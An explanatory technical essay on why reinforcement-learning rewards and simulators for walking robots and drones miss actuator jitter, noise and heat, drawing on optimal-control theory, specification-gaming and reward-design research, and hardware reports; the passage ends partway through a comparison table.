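# Reward functions that miss shaking and actuator noise, and why the gap appears only in deployment

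## How robots learn from rewards, and what shaking and actuator noise are

Engineers train many of today's walking robots by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out movements in a physics simulation, a formula scores them, and the program shifts towards movements that score well. A controller trained this way can score well in simulation and still make a real robot's motors buzz. In *AGILE*, Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026) ran two such controllers for the same dance on a physical humanoid. Both completed the dance, but one made the actuators (the motors with their gears and drive electronics) oscillate audibly.

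Shaking, buzzing, heat and hard footfalls can be missing from the reward formula, which includes only what its designers thought to measure, or from the simulation, which includes only the physics its builders chose to model.

### Observation, action and reward

At each step of a loop, a learned controller receives an observation, which is a list of numbers from the robot's sensors, and returns an action. The policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns the observation into the action. Menlo's *Teaching a humanoid to walk* (2026) lists all 45 numbers that the policy of the company's Asimov humanoid receives. Three give the body's angular velocity, three the direction of gravity and three the commanded motion. The other 36 are the positions and velocities of twelve leg joints and the twelve numbers of the previous action, so the policy receives no measurement of sound or temperature.

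During training a reward function adds a score at every step. The learning algorithm adjusts the network to raise the expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here π is the policy, s is the state of the robot and its surroundings, a is the action, R is the reward function and γ is a discount factor just below 1. Menlo sets γ to 0.99, so at fifty steps a second, a reward two seconds away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

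The trial and error happens in simulation because a physical robot would break before finishing it. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 for parkour using 4,096 simulated copies in parallel, which took about four and a half hours on one graphics card. After training, the network's weights are fixed. The robot runs the policy without the reward function, so a buzzing motor does not change the policy's behaviour.

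### From the network's output to a moving joint

Few of these policies command motor torque directly. The Go2 policy has twelve outputs, one for each joint. Each output is multiplied by 0.125 at the hips or 0.25 at the thighs and calves, then added to the joint's angle in the default stance to give a target angle. An output of 1 at a thigh therefore sets the target 0.25 radians, or about 14 degrees, from the default angle.

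A proportional-derivative (PD) controller then turns the target angle into torque:

$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

The joint's current angle is q and its velocity is q̇. The stiffness K_p pulls the joint towards the target in proportion to the remaining error, and the damping K_d resists motion. In *Deployment-Ready RL*, a talk for robot builders, Morgenstein describes this as a damped virtual spring. *Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026) gives the general form, which allows a non-zero target velocity and adds a torque to cancel gravity.

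A flickering output produces a flickering torque. Wang and colleagues set the stiffness to 25, the damping to 0.5 and the torque limit to 30 newton-metres. Suppose a thigh joint rests at its target and the output jumps by 1, which moves the target by 0.25 radians. The spring term is then 25 × 0.25 = 6.25 newton-metres. If the output swings from +1 to −1 at the next step, the spring term changes by 12.5 newton-metres, about two fifths of the limit, ignoring any joint movement in the meantime.

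The policy typically acts about 50 times a second, while the PD loop in a motor's firmware runs at thousands to tens of thousands of updates a second, according to Morgenstein. At 40,000 updates a second, the firmware corrects the joint 800 times toward a fixed target before the target jumps. The simulated Go2 also holds each target fixed between actions, but its physics runs at 200 Hz, so each action spans only four physics steps.

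Stiffness also affects learning. With a very stiff spring, even a modest output drives the motor to its torque limit, so the random trials at the start of training become close to bang-bang control, which switches between the largest and smallest allowed commands. Morgenstein warns that this produces jittery policies and recommends softer gains in training.

### What a reward contains

A robotics reward is usually a weighted sum of terms. *Training Tips*, a guide from NVIDIA's robot-learning team, sorts these into task (what to achieve), style (how to do it) and regularisation (what to avoid). It advises adding the regularisation terms once the robot can learn the task. The Go2 reward has twenty terms, ten of which are in the table.

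| Term | Kind | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity tracking | Task | +1.5 | Match between commanded and actual horizontal velocity: 1 if exact, falling towards 0 |
| Turning-rate tracking | Task | +1.0 | Match between commanded and actual rate of turn |
| Foot air time | Regularisation | +0.5 | Time a foot spent off the ground before landing, relative to half a second |
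| Vertical velocity | Regularisation | −1.0 | Squared up-and-down speed of the body |
| Roll and pitch rate | Regularisation | −0.05 | Squared speed at which the body tips |
| Action rate | Regularisation | −0.01 | Squared change in the action from one step to the next |
| Joint torque | Regularisation | −0.0001 | Squared torque, summed over the joints |
| Joint power | Regularisation | −0.00002 | Torque times joint speed, summed over the joints |
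| Joint acceleration | Regularisation | −0.00000025 | Squared acceleration, summed over the joints |
| Undesired contacts | Safety | −1.0 | Number of body parts other than feet that press on something |

The weights look very unequal partly because the raw quantities differ so much in size. A joint that changes direction sharply can accelerate at hundreds of radians per second squared, and squaring that figure gives tens of thousands or more.

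The action-rate term targets shaking most directly. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) calls penalties of this kind the prevailing approach for walking robots trained in simulation, and NVIDIA ranks the term first among regularisers for getting a policy onto hardware. However, the penalty can be small compared with the reward for tracking. If the action is the network's raw output and all twelve outputs jump by 1 at every step, the squared changes add up to 12 and the term subtracts 0.12, while perfect velocity tracking adds 1.5. The torque, power and acceleration terms subtract more, but a jittery policy can still score higher than a smooth one if the jitter improves tracking enough.

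None of the twenty terms scores sound or motor temperature. Squared torque roughly stands in for heat, because heat in a motor's windings grows with the square of the current. Foot-strike speed affects the reward only near the edges of gaps and beams, where a separate penalty applies.

### What the simulator computes and what it leaves out

A robot simulator tracks the positions and velocities of rigid parts, the torques at the joints and the forces where bodies touch. Every row of the table uses these quantities except the action rate, which needs only the policy's outputs. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists the effects that simulators usually leave out. Real links bend and vibrate under load. Gears have backlash, a little play between the teeth, and motors lag behind their commands and have dead zones near zero. Battery voltage drops when several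 joints accelerate together, parts wear, and temperature changes how motors and sensors behave. Vendors also put filters and rate limits into their motor firmware, which is often closed to outsiders, and general-purpose simulators do not reproduce them.

Physics simulators leave out sound because their time steps are too long to capture it. According to *Tactile Genesis* (2026), stiff objects vibrate at thousands of cycles a second, while the physics solver takes a few hundred steps a second. A solver at 200 Hz cannot represent any vibration above 100 Hz, and shortening its steps enough would require too much computation for training. *The Sound of Simulation* (2025) comes to the same conclusion about physics-based acoustics and generates audio from simulated video instead. Both projects aim to provide sound as an observation, so that a policy can tell steel from wood or judge how a pour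 is going, and neither tries to penalise motor noise.

Sim-to-real transfer means training a policy in simulation and then running it on a physical robot. The humanoid maker Figure notes in *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* that a policy trained in simulation is guaranteed to work only on the simulated robots. The standard precaution is domain randomisation, which varies the simulated physics during training so that the policy has to cope with a range of robots. Wang and colleagues vary foot friction between 0.2 and 1.5, shift the body's mass by −0.5 to +1 kg, scale the stiffness and damping by factors of 0.8 to 1.2, delay the actuators by up to 15 milliseconds and push the robot every ten seconds.

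Randomising over too wide a range can make training unstable, as Menlo found when it varied body mass by 20%. It randomised only what its engineers knew to differ on the real machine, such as the age of each joint's sensor reading. The simulator's baseline values still need to be right even with randomisation. The Go2's stated maximum joint torque is 45 newton-metres, but Wang and colleagues found that aggressive jumps transferred much better after they lowered the simulated limit to 30.

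Randomisation is also limited to varying parameters the simulator already contains. If the simulator does not model backlash or motor temperature, randomising friction will not add them.

### The physical faults

People tend to describe a misbehaving robot as shaking or loud. Those words cover several different faults, which do not always occur together.

Command jitter is rapid back-and-forth change in the policy's output. It is present in the commands before any motor moves, so engineers can measure it in simulation. *Athena-WBC* (2026), a study of humanoid motion tracking, measures it between 8 and 25 Hz, where 25 Hz is the fastest alternation that a 50 Hz policy can command. In a policy trained without smoothness penalties, high frequencies made up 6.3% of the action's energy, compared with 0.9% in a baseline trained with them. The jittery policy also had the higher success rate, so a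 designer who looked only at task results would have preferred it.

Visible shaking is motion of the robot itself. In *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2025), a baseline policy made the humanoid TOCABI vibrate noticeably in all three hardware walking tests. Bronars and colleagues measured shaking in a robot arm that should have come to rest, flagging a run when the standard deviation of any joint's velocity over the last two seconds exceeded 0.04 radians per second. The threshold is easy to defend because the median was 0.001 for settled runs and 0.675 for shaking runs. Ordinary accuracy scores can fail to reveal shaking at all. In *Switch-JustDance* (2025), which tested humanoid controllers with a console dance game, jerk and acceleration rose sharply on the hardware, while the error in body position changed far less between simulation and reality.

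Audible motor strain is the buzz, whine or rattle of actuators that keep reversing direction. It can accompany shaking, but a joint may also buzz when its movement is too small to see. Gears with play in them can knock at each reversal. The dancing humanoid at the start of this section completed its routine despite this noise.

Footstep impact is a different source of noise, and smooth commands don't prevent it, because a leg can swing down without shaking and still land hard. *Olaf* (2025), a paper on a walking robot version of Disney's snowman, added a reward term that penalizes hard landings. The term lowered the mean sound level over a five-minute run by 13.5 decibels, roughly a twentyfold drop in acoustic power, and left the gait largely the same. Without the term, the feet reached higher peak speeds at impact.

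Overheating is silent and may show no sign until the robot stops. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) describes a walking test at one metre per second with a 3 kg load. A policy trained without a temperature term walked for 7 minutes before the front-left knee motor overheated, while one trained with the term walked for more than 26 minutes, until the battery ran out. Overheating is easy to miss in training because it takes minutes to develop and the Go2's training episodes last 20 seconds at most, too short to reveal it unless the designers model temperature and start some episodes with warm motors. However, *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) points out that a policy trained to avoid heat may stay cautious even when its motors are cool, and so handle rough ground less well.

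### Specification gap and simulator gap

A specification gap is a difference between what the designers want and what the reward function scores. A simulator gap is a difference between how the simulated and physical robots respond to the same actions. If a policy also shakes in simulation and loses little reward for it, the problem is a specification gap. If its commands are smooth in simulation and the shaking starts only on the physical robot, a simulator gap is the most likely cause.

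The usual measure of transfer can miss a specification gap entirely. Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap as the difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in reality:

$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right|$$

Both returns use the same reward function. If that function has no term for noise, a robot that walks at the commanded speed can have no gap between the two returns, even if its motors are very loud.

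Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead. They count the training environment as part of the task specification, so a wrong assumption about simulated physics is also misspecification. That seems right for a general account of what can go wrong in training, but it is too coarse for someone with a shaking robot, because a missing reward term and a wrong motor model need different repairs.

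The two gaps can also hide each other. NVIDIA warns that high simulated friction or damping can hide noisy actions. If the reward doesn't discourage jittery commands, the simulated joints can absorb the jitter, and the motion looks smooth until real joints receive the same commands. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the problem to researchers, who tend to design rewards around the simulator they have and so leave real-world cases uncovered.

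Shaking alone is weak evidence of a bad reward. In the arm experiments of Bronars and colleagues, stiff and heavily damped PD gains led to high-frequency oscillation on the real robot, even after the team had fitted the simulator to each gain setting and randomised its parameters. The PD controller was stable when given smooth commands, and the oscillation appeared only with the policy in the loop. The team hypothesises that stiff gains amplify small modelling errors, the policy reacts to the result, and each reaction moves the arm further from the conditions seen in training. Slowing the policy from 100 to 10 actions a second cut the share of runs with shaking from 21.8% to 5.0%, without changing what the designers wanted the arm to do.

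Menlo's humanoid oscillated violently on startup, and Menlo's *Practical Issues in Policy Deployment* reports that adding rewards did not solve the problem. The engineers had to fix two causes. The policy had learned underdamped behaviour from the gains used in simulation, so it overshot and swung back. Joint readings also arrived late and out of order, so the policy corrected errors that no longer existed.

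A robot can tremble even when the reward and the physics are both sound. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026), another humanoid dance project, reports a policy that was excellent in simulation but made the real robot tremble, veer and fall. The export software had written wrong configuration values into the policy file, which still contained the right network and loaded without an error. Repairing the file took seconds and fixed the problem without any retraining.

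## Theory: why optimising an incomplete reward produces shaking

If a reward scores only the robot's motion, the best possible policy can be one that switches the motors back and forth between their limits, even in a simulator with no errors. This is an old result of optimal control, the mathematics of choosing commands over time to maximise a score. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) used it to explain why trained policies tend to favour the largest and smallest commands allowed, as practitioners had often noticed.

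### When extreme commands are optimal

Suppose the command a enters the physics linearly, an arrangement that engineers call control-affine:

$$\dot{s} = f(s) + g(s)\,a, \qquad -1 \le a \le 1$$

Here f describes how the state s changes under a zero command, and g describes how strongly the command affects each part of the state. A legged robot roughly fits this form while its contacts don't change, because its joint accelerations are linear in the torques, and the PD controller makes torque linear in the policy's output until the motor reaches its limit.

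The designer wants the largest total of a state reward r minus an action cost c over an episode of length T:

$$\max \int_0^T \big[\, r(s) - c(a)\, \big]\, dt$$

A command affects this total through its immediate cost and through the states it leads to. The Hamiltonian puts both effects into one quantity for each moment:

$$H = r(s) - c(a) + p^{\top}\big(f(s) + g(s)\,a\big)$$

The vector p, called the costate, gives the value in future reward of a small change in each part of the state. Pontryagin's maximum principle states that an optimal command maximises H at every moment. Only two terms of H contain a, so the optimal command is whatever maximises

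$$\sigma a - c(a), \qquad \sigma = p^{\top} g(s)$$

The number σ is the future reward gained per unit of command. Everything else depends on the form of c.

With no action penalty, σa is linear in a, so its maximum over the interval is at one end. If a push helps at all, a full-strength push helps more. The optimal command is therefore +1 when σ is positive and −1 when σ is negative, which is bang-bang control.

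With c = |a|, the penalty is 1 per unit of command. The best command is zero while σ lies between −1 and 1, and it jumps to full strength outside that range. The robot alternates between coasting and pushing as hard as it can, a pattern known as bang-off-bang.

With c = a², the expression σa − a² peaks at a = σ/2. The command follows σ smoothly and reaches its limit only when |σ| ≥ 2, so the result is generally neither bang-bang nor bang-off-bang. If the cost is ka², the command is σ/(2k) and reaches its limit when |σ| ≥ 2k. As k shrinks, the command is at its limits more of the time, and a very small squared cost gives almost the same behaviour as none.

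### Singular arcs and chattering

Bang-bang control does not always cause shaking. For example, a cart can reach its destination by accelerating fully and then braking fully, which takes only one switch. The control switches rapidly when the switching function σ stays at or near zero.

If σ is exactly zero over an interval, called a singular arc, H does not depend on the command, and the maximum principle does not determine the command. The best command there may be an intermediate value, such as the thrust that keeps a drone level. Because H is linear in the command, maximising it moment by moment never singles out an intermediate value. *Optimal multi-parameter control of trapped active matter* (2026), a physics paper, describes how a controller can approach the same effect by switching between the extremes faster and faster. For example, alternating equally between +1 and −1 gives an average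 of zero. Engineers call this rapid switching chattering.

The standard example is Fuller's problem, the starting point of *Regularization of chattering phenomena via bounded variation controls* (Caponigro, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2013). A unit mass slides on a frictionless line under a force between −1 and 1, and must come to rest at the origin. The cost is the squared distance from the origin, integrated over time, with no penalty for force or for changes in force. The only optimal solution chatters, switching the force between its extremes infinitely many times at ever shorter intervals. Caponigro and colleagues cite a proof that, among problems with one command and a control-affine Hamiltonian, those with chattering solutions form an open set, so small changes to such a problem do not remove the chattering.

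Seyde and colleagues write that a controllable linear system with fixed dynamics has no singular arcs, which is true for minimum-time problems. But Fuller's mass is such a system, and it chatters under a position-error cost.

The gain from chattering can be tiny. Caponigro and colleagues added a penalty equal to a small weight ε times the total variation of the command, meaning the summed size of all its changes. Infinite switching then incurs an infinite penalty, so any positive ε rules it out. They proved, under conditions on how easily the system can be steered, that the penalised solution's value on the original objective approaches the true minimum as ε shrinks to zero. A control without chattering can therefore score as close to the optimum as the designer likes. *Chattering Phenomena in Time-Optimal Control for High-Order Chain-of-Integrator Systems* (2024) gives an example in which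 a chattering optimum reached its target in 12.6645 units of time and an approximate solution took 12.6667, about 0.017% longer. An exact optimiser still returns the chattering solution, because nothing in the score offsets even that small gain.

A real policy acts at fixed time steps, so it cannot switch infinitely often. Pontryagin's principle holds in discrete time only under further assumptions, one of which is that the set of allowed commands has no gaps. A policy limited to −1 and +1 breaks that assumption. Seyde and colleagues found that the time steps in their benchmarks, which run at 40 to 100 Hz, were short enough for the continuous-time result to be a good approximation.

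Fixed steps can also cause switching. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes a quadrotor flying along the centreline of a narrow gate. The controller may alternate between maximum and minimum thrust because it can choose only those two values. The paper addresses this by adding the midpoint as a third choice.

### Do trained policies behave this way?

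Learning algorithms rarely find exact optima, so Seyde and colleagues tested how closely trained policies follow the theory. A typical policy sets the mean and spread of a bell curve, then draws its command from that curve. They replaced the bell curve with a weighted coin flip between the two extreme commands for each joint, and trained both kinds of policy with four learning algorithms. The simulated bodies came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard benchmark set that includes a walker, a cheetah, a quadruped and a humanoid.

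The coin-flip policies performed about as well as the ordinary ones on most tasks. One exception was swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, where the reward includes a penalty on actions. The coin-flip policy balanced the pole but still incurred the penalty for full-strength commands, whereas the ordinary policy could reduce its commands to nearly zero. The ordinary policies also drifted to extreme commands without being restricted to them, most consistently on the walker, the quadruped and a task of spinning an object with a finger.

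Coin-flip policies might have scored well only because large random commands explore more. To check this, the team trained coin-flip and ordinary students to imitate a finished ordinary policy, which removes most of the need for exploration. The coin-flip students still did about as well as the ordinary ones on every task except the humanoid.

The switching caused little trouble in simulation, where the two kinds of policy were about equally robust to sensor noise, delays, dropped readings and changes to the body. Seyde and colleagues suggest that the body acts as a low-pass filter, smoothing out fast changes in force before they show in the motion. This filtering does no harm in a simulator, but on a physical robot the gears and windings do part of it, and they wear and heat up in the process.

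When the walker and quadruped rewards also penalised large commands and changes in command, the actions became smaller and smoother. The gaits became only slightly more robust, and the quadruped did worse on the original reward, so some of its switching had been earning reward.

Action penalties also interfered with learning when rewards were rare. On versions of the tasks that rewarded only fairly good performance, ordinary policies with an action penalty ended at a return of zero because they avoided the penalty by doing nothing and never found the reward. The coin-flip policies solved these tasks because they could not reduce the penalty by staying still. This supports NVIDIA's advice to add regularisation late.

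Extreme commands don't always come from the reward, so saturation alone is poor evidence that the reward favours it. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) traces saturated commands to high learning rates and a lack of smoothness regularisation, and reports oscillation even in a policy that was not saturated. Shamass (2026) tested the link between reward and saturation more cleanly in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, using a cart that must stop at a target as soon as possible, for which the optimal control is bang-bang. An ordinary learning algorithm scored −31.6, close to the optimum of −30.3, and used near-limit commands on 32% of steps. When Shamass changed the learning rule to push commands outwards, the new policies used near-limit commands on 99% of steps but scored −195.5, because they hardly ever switched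 at the right time.

### A penalty can be present and still too weak

Suppose a jittery policy earns 0.97 per step for tracking and changes its action by 0.40 at each step. A smooth policy earns 0.95 and changes its action by 0.02. The numbers are invented, but the small difference in tracking is typical of the problem. With a smoothness penalty of w times the squared change, the two scores per step are:

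$$\text{jittery: } 0.97 - 0.16\,w \qquad\qquad \text{smooth: } 0.95 - 0.0004\,w$$

The smooth policy scores higher only when 0.1596w exceeds 0.02, so w must be above about 0.125. At w = 0.01 the jittery policy still scores higher, 0.968 to 0.950, so the reward function's optimum is jittery even though the function includes a term for jitter.

The threshold depends on how the designers define the penalty, so nobody can judge a smoothness penalty from its name and weight alone. If twelve joints all changed by these amounts and the penalty summed over them, the threshold would fall to about 0.0104. Units matter even more. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) gave the action rate a weight of 0.001, but they divided each change by the control step of 0.01 seconds before squaring it, which is equivalent to a weight of 10 on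 the plain squared change.

Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies*, had this problem with a laboratory cart and pendulum. Their reward for swinging the pendulum up subtracted 0.01 times the squared motor voltage. If the formula takes the voltage in volts, the penalty for using the full 10 volts was 1 per step, compared with 10 for a pendulum hanging straight down. The policy succeeded in simulation, but on the real cart the voltage went almost from one limit to the other in under 0.05 seconds, the wheels slipped, and a plastic wheel broke within about two seconds. Xu and Tran also suspect sensor noise and errors in the model, so the weak penalty may not be the whole cause.

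The squared-voltage penalty also targeted the wrong quantity. It depends only on the size of each command, so jumping from +10 to −10 volts is penalised no more than staying at +10. Penalising the change in voltage from one command to the next would have discouraged the jump.

### What happens to an attribute the reward leaves out

The optimal-control result concerns commands. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked more broadly what happens to anything people care about when the objective omits it.

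The model describes the world with L attributes, each defined so that human utility U rises with it. For a robot these might be tracking accuracy, quietness and cool motors. A state s is possible if C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so at the limit of what is possible, one attribute can improve only if another gets worse. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value b_i. The robot maximises a proxy objective that rises with J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and does not depend on the others.

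Their first theorem states that if the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. To prove this, suppose the robot has settled with some quietness left. Giving up a little quietness would relax the constraint and allow slightly better tracking. This would raise the proxy, so the robot was not at its optimum.

That may not be a disaster, since the lowest value could be tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions for real harm. The first is that, for any level of utility, the possible states with at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are one way to meet this condition. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. When both hold, optimising the proxy eventually brings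 human utility below any given level, whatever the algorithm. The paper's example is a content-recommendation system with four attributes, two of which are in the proxy. Utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

A reward that includes every relevant attribute can still fail if it weights them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) considers proxies that contain everything people value but trade the items off at the wrong rates, as when people value 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b. If some state on the frontier of what is achievable is bad enough for people, optimising some proxy of this kind leads to it. A smoothness penalty weighted below the threshold is a small example of the same error.

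Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied remedies. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, gains on a suitable proxy are real gains. The low-pass filter that Xu and Tran added to the commands after the wheel broke is similar, because it limits fast changes without a term in the reward. Another remedy is to keep revising the proxy so that it always contains the attributes that matter most in the current state. This guarantees improvement in small steps, provided the robot is "efficient", meaning it never sacrifices an omitted attribute without some gain for the proxy.

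### Does shaking meet the conditions?

The exchange argument works only if shaking increases the reward. Some faults leave the reward unchanged, and the theorem does not cover them.

Jitter that improves tracking raises the reward. The switching in Fuller's problem is an example, as was part of the switching in the simulated quadruped. The jittery but more successful policy in *Athena-WBC* is probably another. The prediction that an omitted attribute falls to its minimum is too strong for a robot, because past some point more jitter makes tracking worse. The optimum is the point where more jitter stops improving tracking.

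Other faults can be removed with little loss of reward. The *Olaf* robot became much quieter with little change to its gait, so its loud footsteps cannot have added much reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses the word "consequentialist" for rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions behind them. A velocity-tracking term is one such reward, so two policies that produce the same body motion get the same score, even if one reverses its motors far more often.

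When the reward is neutral, the behaviour depends on the network's initial weights, the random exploration and the point at which training stops. The resulting policy can still be good. Xu and Tran trained a separate policy to keep the pendulum balanced, with a reward of 1 whenever the cart was near the centre and the pendulum near upright, and 0 otherwise. The reward had no action cost, so any command that kept the system in that region was equally good. This made a bad policy possible but did not favour one. The trained policy worked on the physical cart and recovered from taps that tilted the pendulum by up to about 14 degrees.

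A robot may also keep a flawed behaviour after it stops being useful. Jeon and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid without any posture terms in the reward, and it ran with its legs turned inward. They think this stance most likely gave sideways stability and prevented falls early in training. The robot kept the stance afterwards, although it seemed to hurt fast turns.

The two kinds of fault need different penalties. If a fault leaves the reward unchanged, any positive penalty makes the better policy optimal, although a very small one may have no visible effect amid training noise. If the fault raises the reward, the penalty has to exceed a threshold, and tracking gets slightly worse once it does. Raising the penalty weight in steps while monitoring the tracking score therefore helps to distinguish the two. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for repeated revision does not cover neutral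 faults, because a motor that buzzes for no gain violates the efficiency assumption.

The condition on the lowest possible value matters because motor limits and the control rate cap how violently a robot can shake, which limits how far utility can fall. On some machines the worst case is a faint hum, which usually doesn't outweigh better tracking, but on others it is a broken wheel, which does. The theorem also assumes that optimisation eventually reaches the best possible proxy score, but robot training stops after a fixed budget.

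### Why potential-based shaping cannot repair an omission

Designers often add extra reward terms to help a robot learn faster, but these can backfire. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a case from 1998 in which researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle went round in circles, collecting the reward on every lap.

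Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and rewards each step by the change:

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Added up over an episode with discounting, neighbouring terms cancel. If the potential is bounded and the episode has no end, only the first term is left:

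$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The returns of all policies that start from the same state shift by the same amount, so their ranking does not change. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, which matters because trained policies are seldom exactly optimal.

This guarantee is valuable when the original reward is right, but it also preserves the mistake when that reward omits shaking. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for the undiscounted case, where the extra rewards around any closed loop of states must add up to zero. Shaking is such a loop, in which a joint moves out, comes back and repeats. A potential-based term adds back on the return whatever it subtracted on the way out. Including the previous action in the state does not help, because the terms cancel in the same way. Shamass's cart task had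 a potential-based term built from position and speed, and its optimum was still bang-bang.

A smoothness penalty accumulates for as long as the shaking lasts, rather than cancelling. If an action alternates between +0.2 and −0.2, each reversal subtracts 0.16w from the reward, and each full cycle subtracts 0.32w. Because the penalty changes which policy is best, it can correct the reward's omission of shaking, but it can also make the wrong policy best, such as one that barely moves. CAPS and other forms of policy regularisation also change what training optimises, but through the training loss.

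Jeon and colleagues split their reward terms this way when they trained a humanoid to run. They kept the penalties on action rate and torque as direct terms. They tried the posture terms, which covered body orientation, height and leg alignment, in both direct and potential-based form. Learning was only slightly faster with the potential-based form, but it was much less sensitive to the choice of reward weights.

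Both versions also corrected the inward-turned legs, even though a potential-based term should not change which gait is best. The turned-in gait may never have been the best one under the original reward, and the extra term guided learning past it. Alternatively, the correction may have happened because the terms were not strictly potential-based. The team left the discount factor γ out of the formula for F to keep training stable. With a discount of 0.99 elsewhere, the terms then no longer cancel completely, and the remainder is equivalent to a direct posture reward at 1% of full strength.

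### A written reward as evidence of intent

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as the fixed target assumed so far. Designers choose a reward by imagining or testing how the robot will behave in certain settings, so the reward is informative about what they want in those settings but may provide no information about others.

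Their model describes a reward by a list of weights on features of the robot's behaviour. The designer has true weights w* in mind but writes down proxy weights w̃ while thinking of a training environment M̃. The probability of choosing a particular proxy is

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,\big]\big)$$

Here ξ is the behaviour that the proxy produces in the training environment, φ(ξ) lists the features of that behaviour, and β expresses how good the designer is at choosing a proxy. The designer is likely to choose a proxy that leads to behaviour they truly value in training. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights, given the chosen proxy.

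The team tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wrote a reward for a training map of dirt and grass. The test map was 5% lava, which the reward did not cover. A robot that optimised the reward as written often drove through the lava. A robot using the team's method inferred that the training map held no information about the value of lava, planned for the worst case and mostly went round it. The method still helped in a harder version, where the robot received only raw measurements and had no specific feature for lava. It did much worse when the reward depended on the output of a terrain classifier that had not been trained on lava.

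As with lava, if a simulator computes neither motor noise nor heat, every policy has the same value for those features during training. The designer's choice of reward then gives no information about their true weights, so the probabilities assigned to those weights don't change. The lack of a noise term is therefore not evidence that the designer would accept a loud robot.

Command jitter is different because it already appears in simulation. If a designer could have measured it there and added no penalty, that is some evidence that the designer didn't mind it. The model would lead to the same conclusion even if the designer had never looked at the commands. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers' errors is simple and does not cover systematic bias.

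The method used in Lavaland is hard to apply to a walking robot for other reasons too. It has to solve a planning problem repeatedly, which is slow for complex bodies. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can compute, and a robot without a microphone cannot compute its own loudness. Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including things the designer would have liked, and much is unfamiliar when the robot first leaves the simulator.

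A later method is closer to how robot builders work. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment and treats all of them as evidence about one underlying intent. The method could then use both a reward written for the simulator and another written after hearing the robot walk, treating each as evidence from the setting in which the designer wrote it.

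## Reports from hardware: faults that appeared on the physical robot

### Neuroflight: accurate tracking and hot motors

In 2019 Koch and colleagues at Boston University described Neuroflight, a system for training neural-network flight controllers in simulation and loading them onto a racing drone. The pilot's sticks set how fast the drone should roll, pitch and yaw, and the network sets four motor commands between 0 and 1 to match those rates. The policies tracked the rates well in simulation. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) reports that only one out of dozens was controllable on the real drone, and that even that one made the motors run hot.

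The reward did include a smoothness term, which subtracted 100 times the largest change in any motor command since the previous step. A second term added up to 1,000 per step while the tracking error stayed within a set band, with more added when motor output was lower. A third added the size of any decrease in the error and subtracted the size of any increase. The other two subtracted very large amounts, one for commands above full power and the other for idle motors when the pilot wanted the drone to turn.

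These weights heavily favoured tracking. With the motors at 30% on average, each step inside the error band earned a reward of 700, while swinging a motor through half its range incurred a penalty of 50. Jitter that kept the drone inside the band would have gained much more reward than it lost. The third term did not discourage oscillation, because its gains and losses cancel over a full cycle, as they do in potential-based shaping. The policy's only inputs were the tracking error and the latest change in that error. They did not include its previous command, although the smoothness term penalised any departure from that command.

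The same group measured the result in a second paper, *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020). They compared the best Neuroflight policy with a tuned PID controller, the conventional feedback controller on drones. Their roughness score averages the strength of the frequencies in the motor signal, giving higher frequencies more weight.

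| | PID controller | Best Neuroflight policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking error in simulation (degrees per second) | 11.41 | 7.30 |
| Tracking error in flight (degrees per second) | 5.01 | 5.19 |
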